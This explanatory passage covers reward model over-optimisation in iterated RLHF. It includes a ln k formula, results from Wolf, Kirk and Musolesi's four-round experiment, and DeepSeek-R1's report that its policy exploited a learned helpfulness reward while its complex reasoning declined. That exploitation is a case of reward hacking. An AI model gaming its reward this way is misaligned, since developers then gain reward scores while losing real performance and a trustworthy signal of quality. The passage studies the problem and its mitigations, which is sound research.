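Retraining over *k* rounds adds *bd* ln *k* compared with a single round. Two rounds add 0.69*bd*, three add 1.10*bd* and four add 1.39*bd*, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The estimate assumes that distances can be summed across rounds and that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the reward model over four rounds. In each round, a 410M policy answered 1,000 prompts, a 7B gold model labelled pairs of answers, and a 70M or 160M reward model learned from the labelled pairs. After one round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In runs that restarted the policy each round, the score after four rounds stayed positive at high divergence for every method of combining data across rounds.

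Training on the pairs from all rounds worked best. Part of the advantage comes from up to four times as much data, but reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 pairs also clearly beat those from the first round, so the new responses themselves helped. At 70M, averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, but at 160M ensembles came closer to the best method.

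Most methods gained little after the third round, which fits the slow growth of ln *k*, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The results match the formula only qualitatively, because the best method restarted the policy from its SFT checkpoint each round, so the distances didn't add up as the formula assumes. Restarting mattered because when Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, better reward models couldn't undo the over-optimisation from earlier rounds.

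A teacher makes retraining easier, but new labels from the same teacher only bring the reward model closer to the teacher's preferences, not to people's. The experiment couldn't show this limit because its gold model both labelled the pairs and defined success. The experiment also used models that are very small by current standards.

### Reports from developers

Over-optimisation also occurs in large training runs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the policy exploited a learned reward model for helpfulness, gaining reward while its performance on complex reasoning fell. The decline appeared on a separate test with checkable answers, which the reward model did not score.

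DeepSeek limited the damage mainly through the order of training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that also covers later models, DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards while the policy learned to reason, then added learned preference rewards in the last RL stage. This shortens the policy's exposure to the learned reward but doesn't make the reward model harder to exploit.
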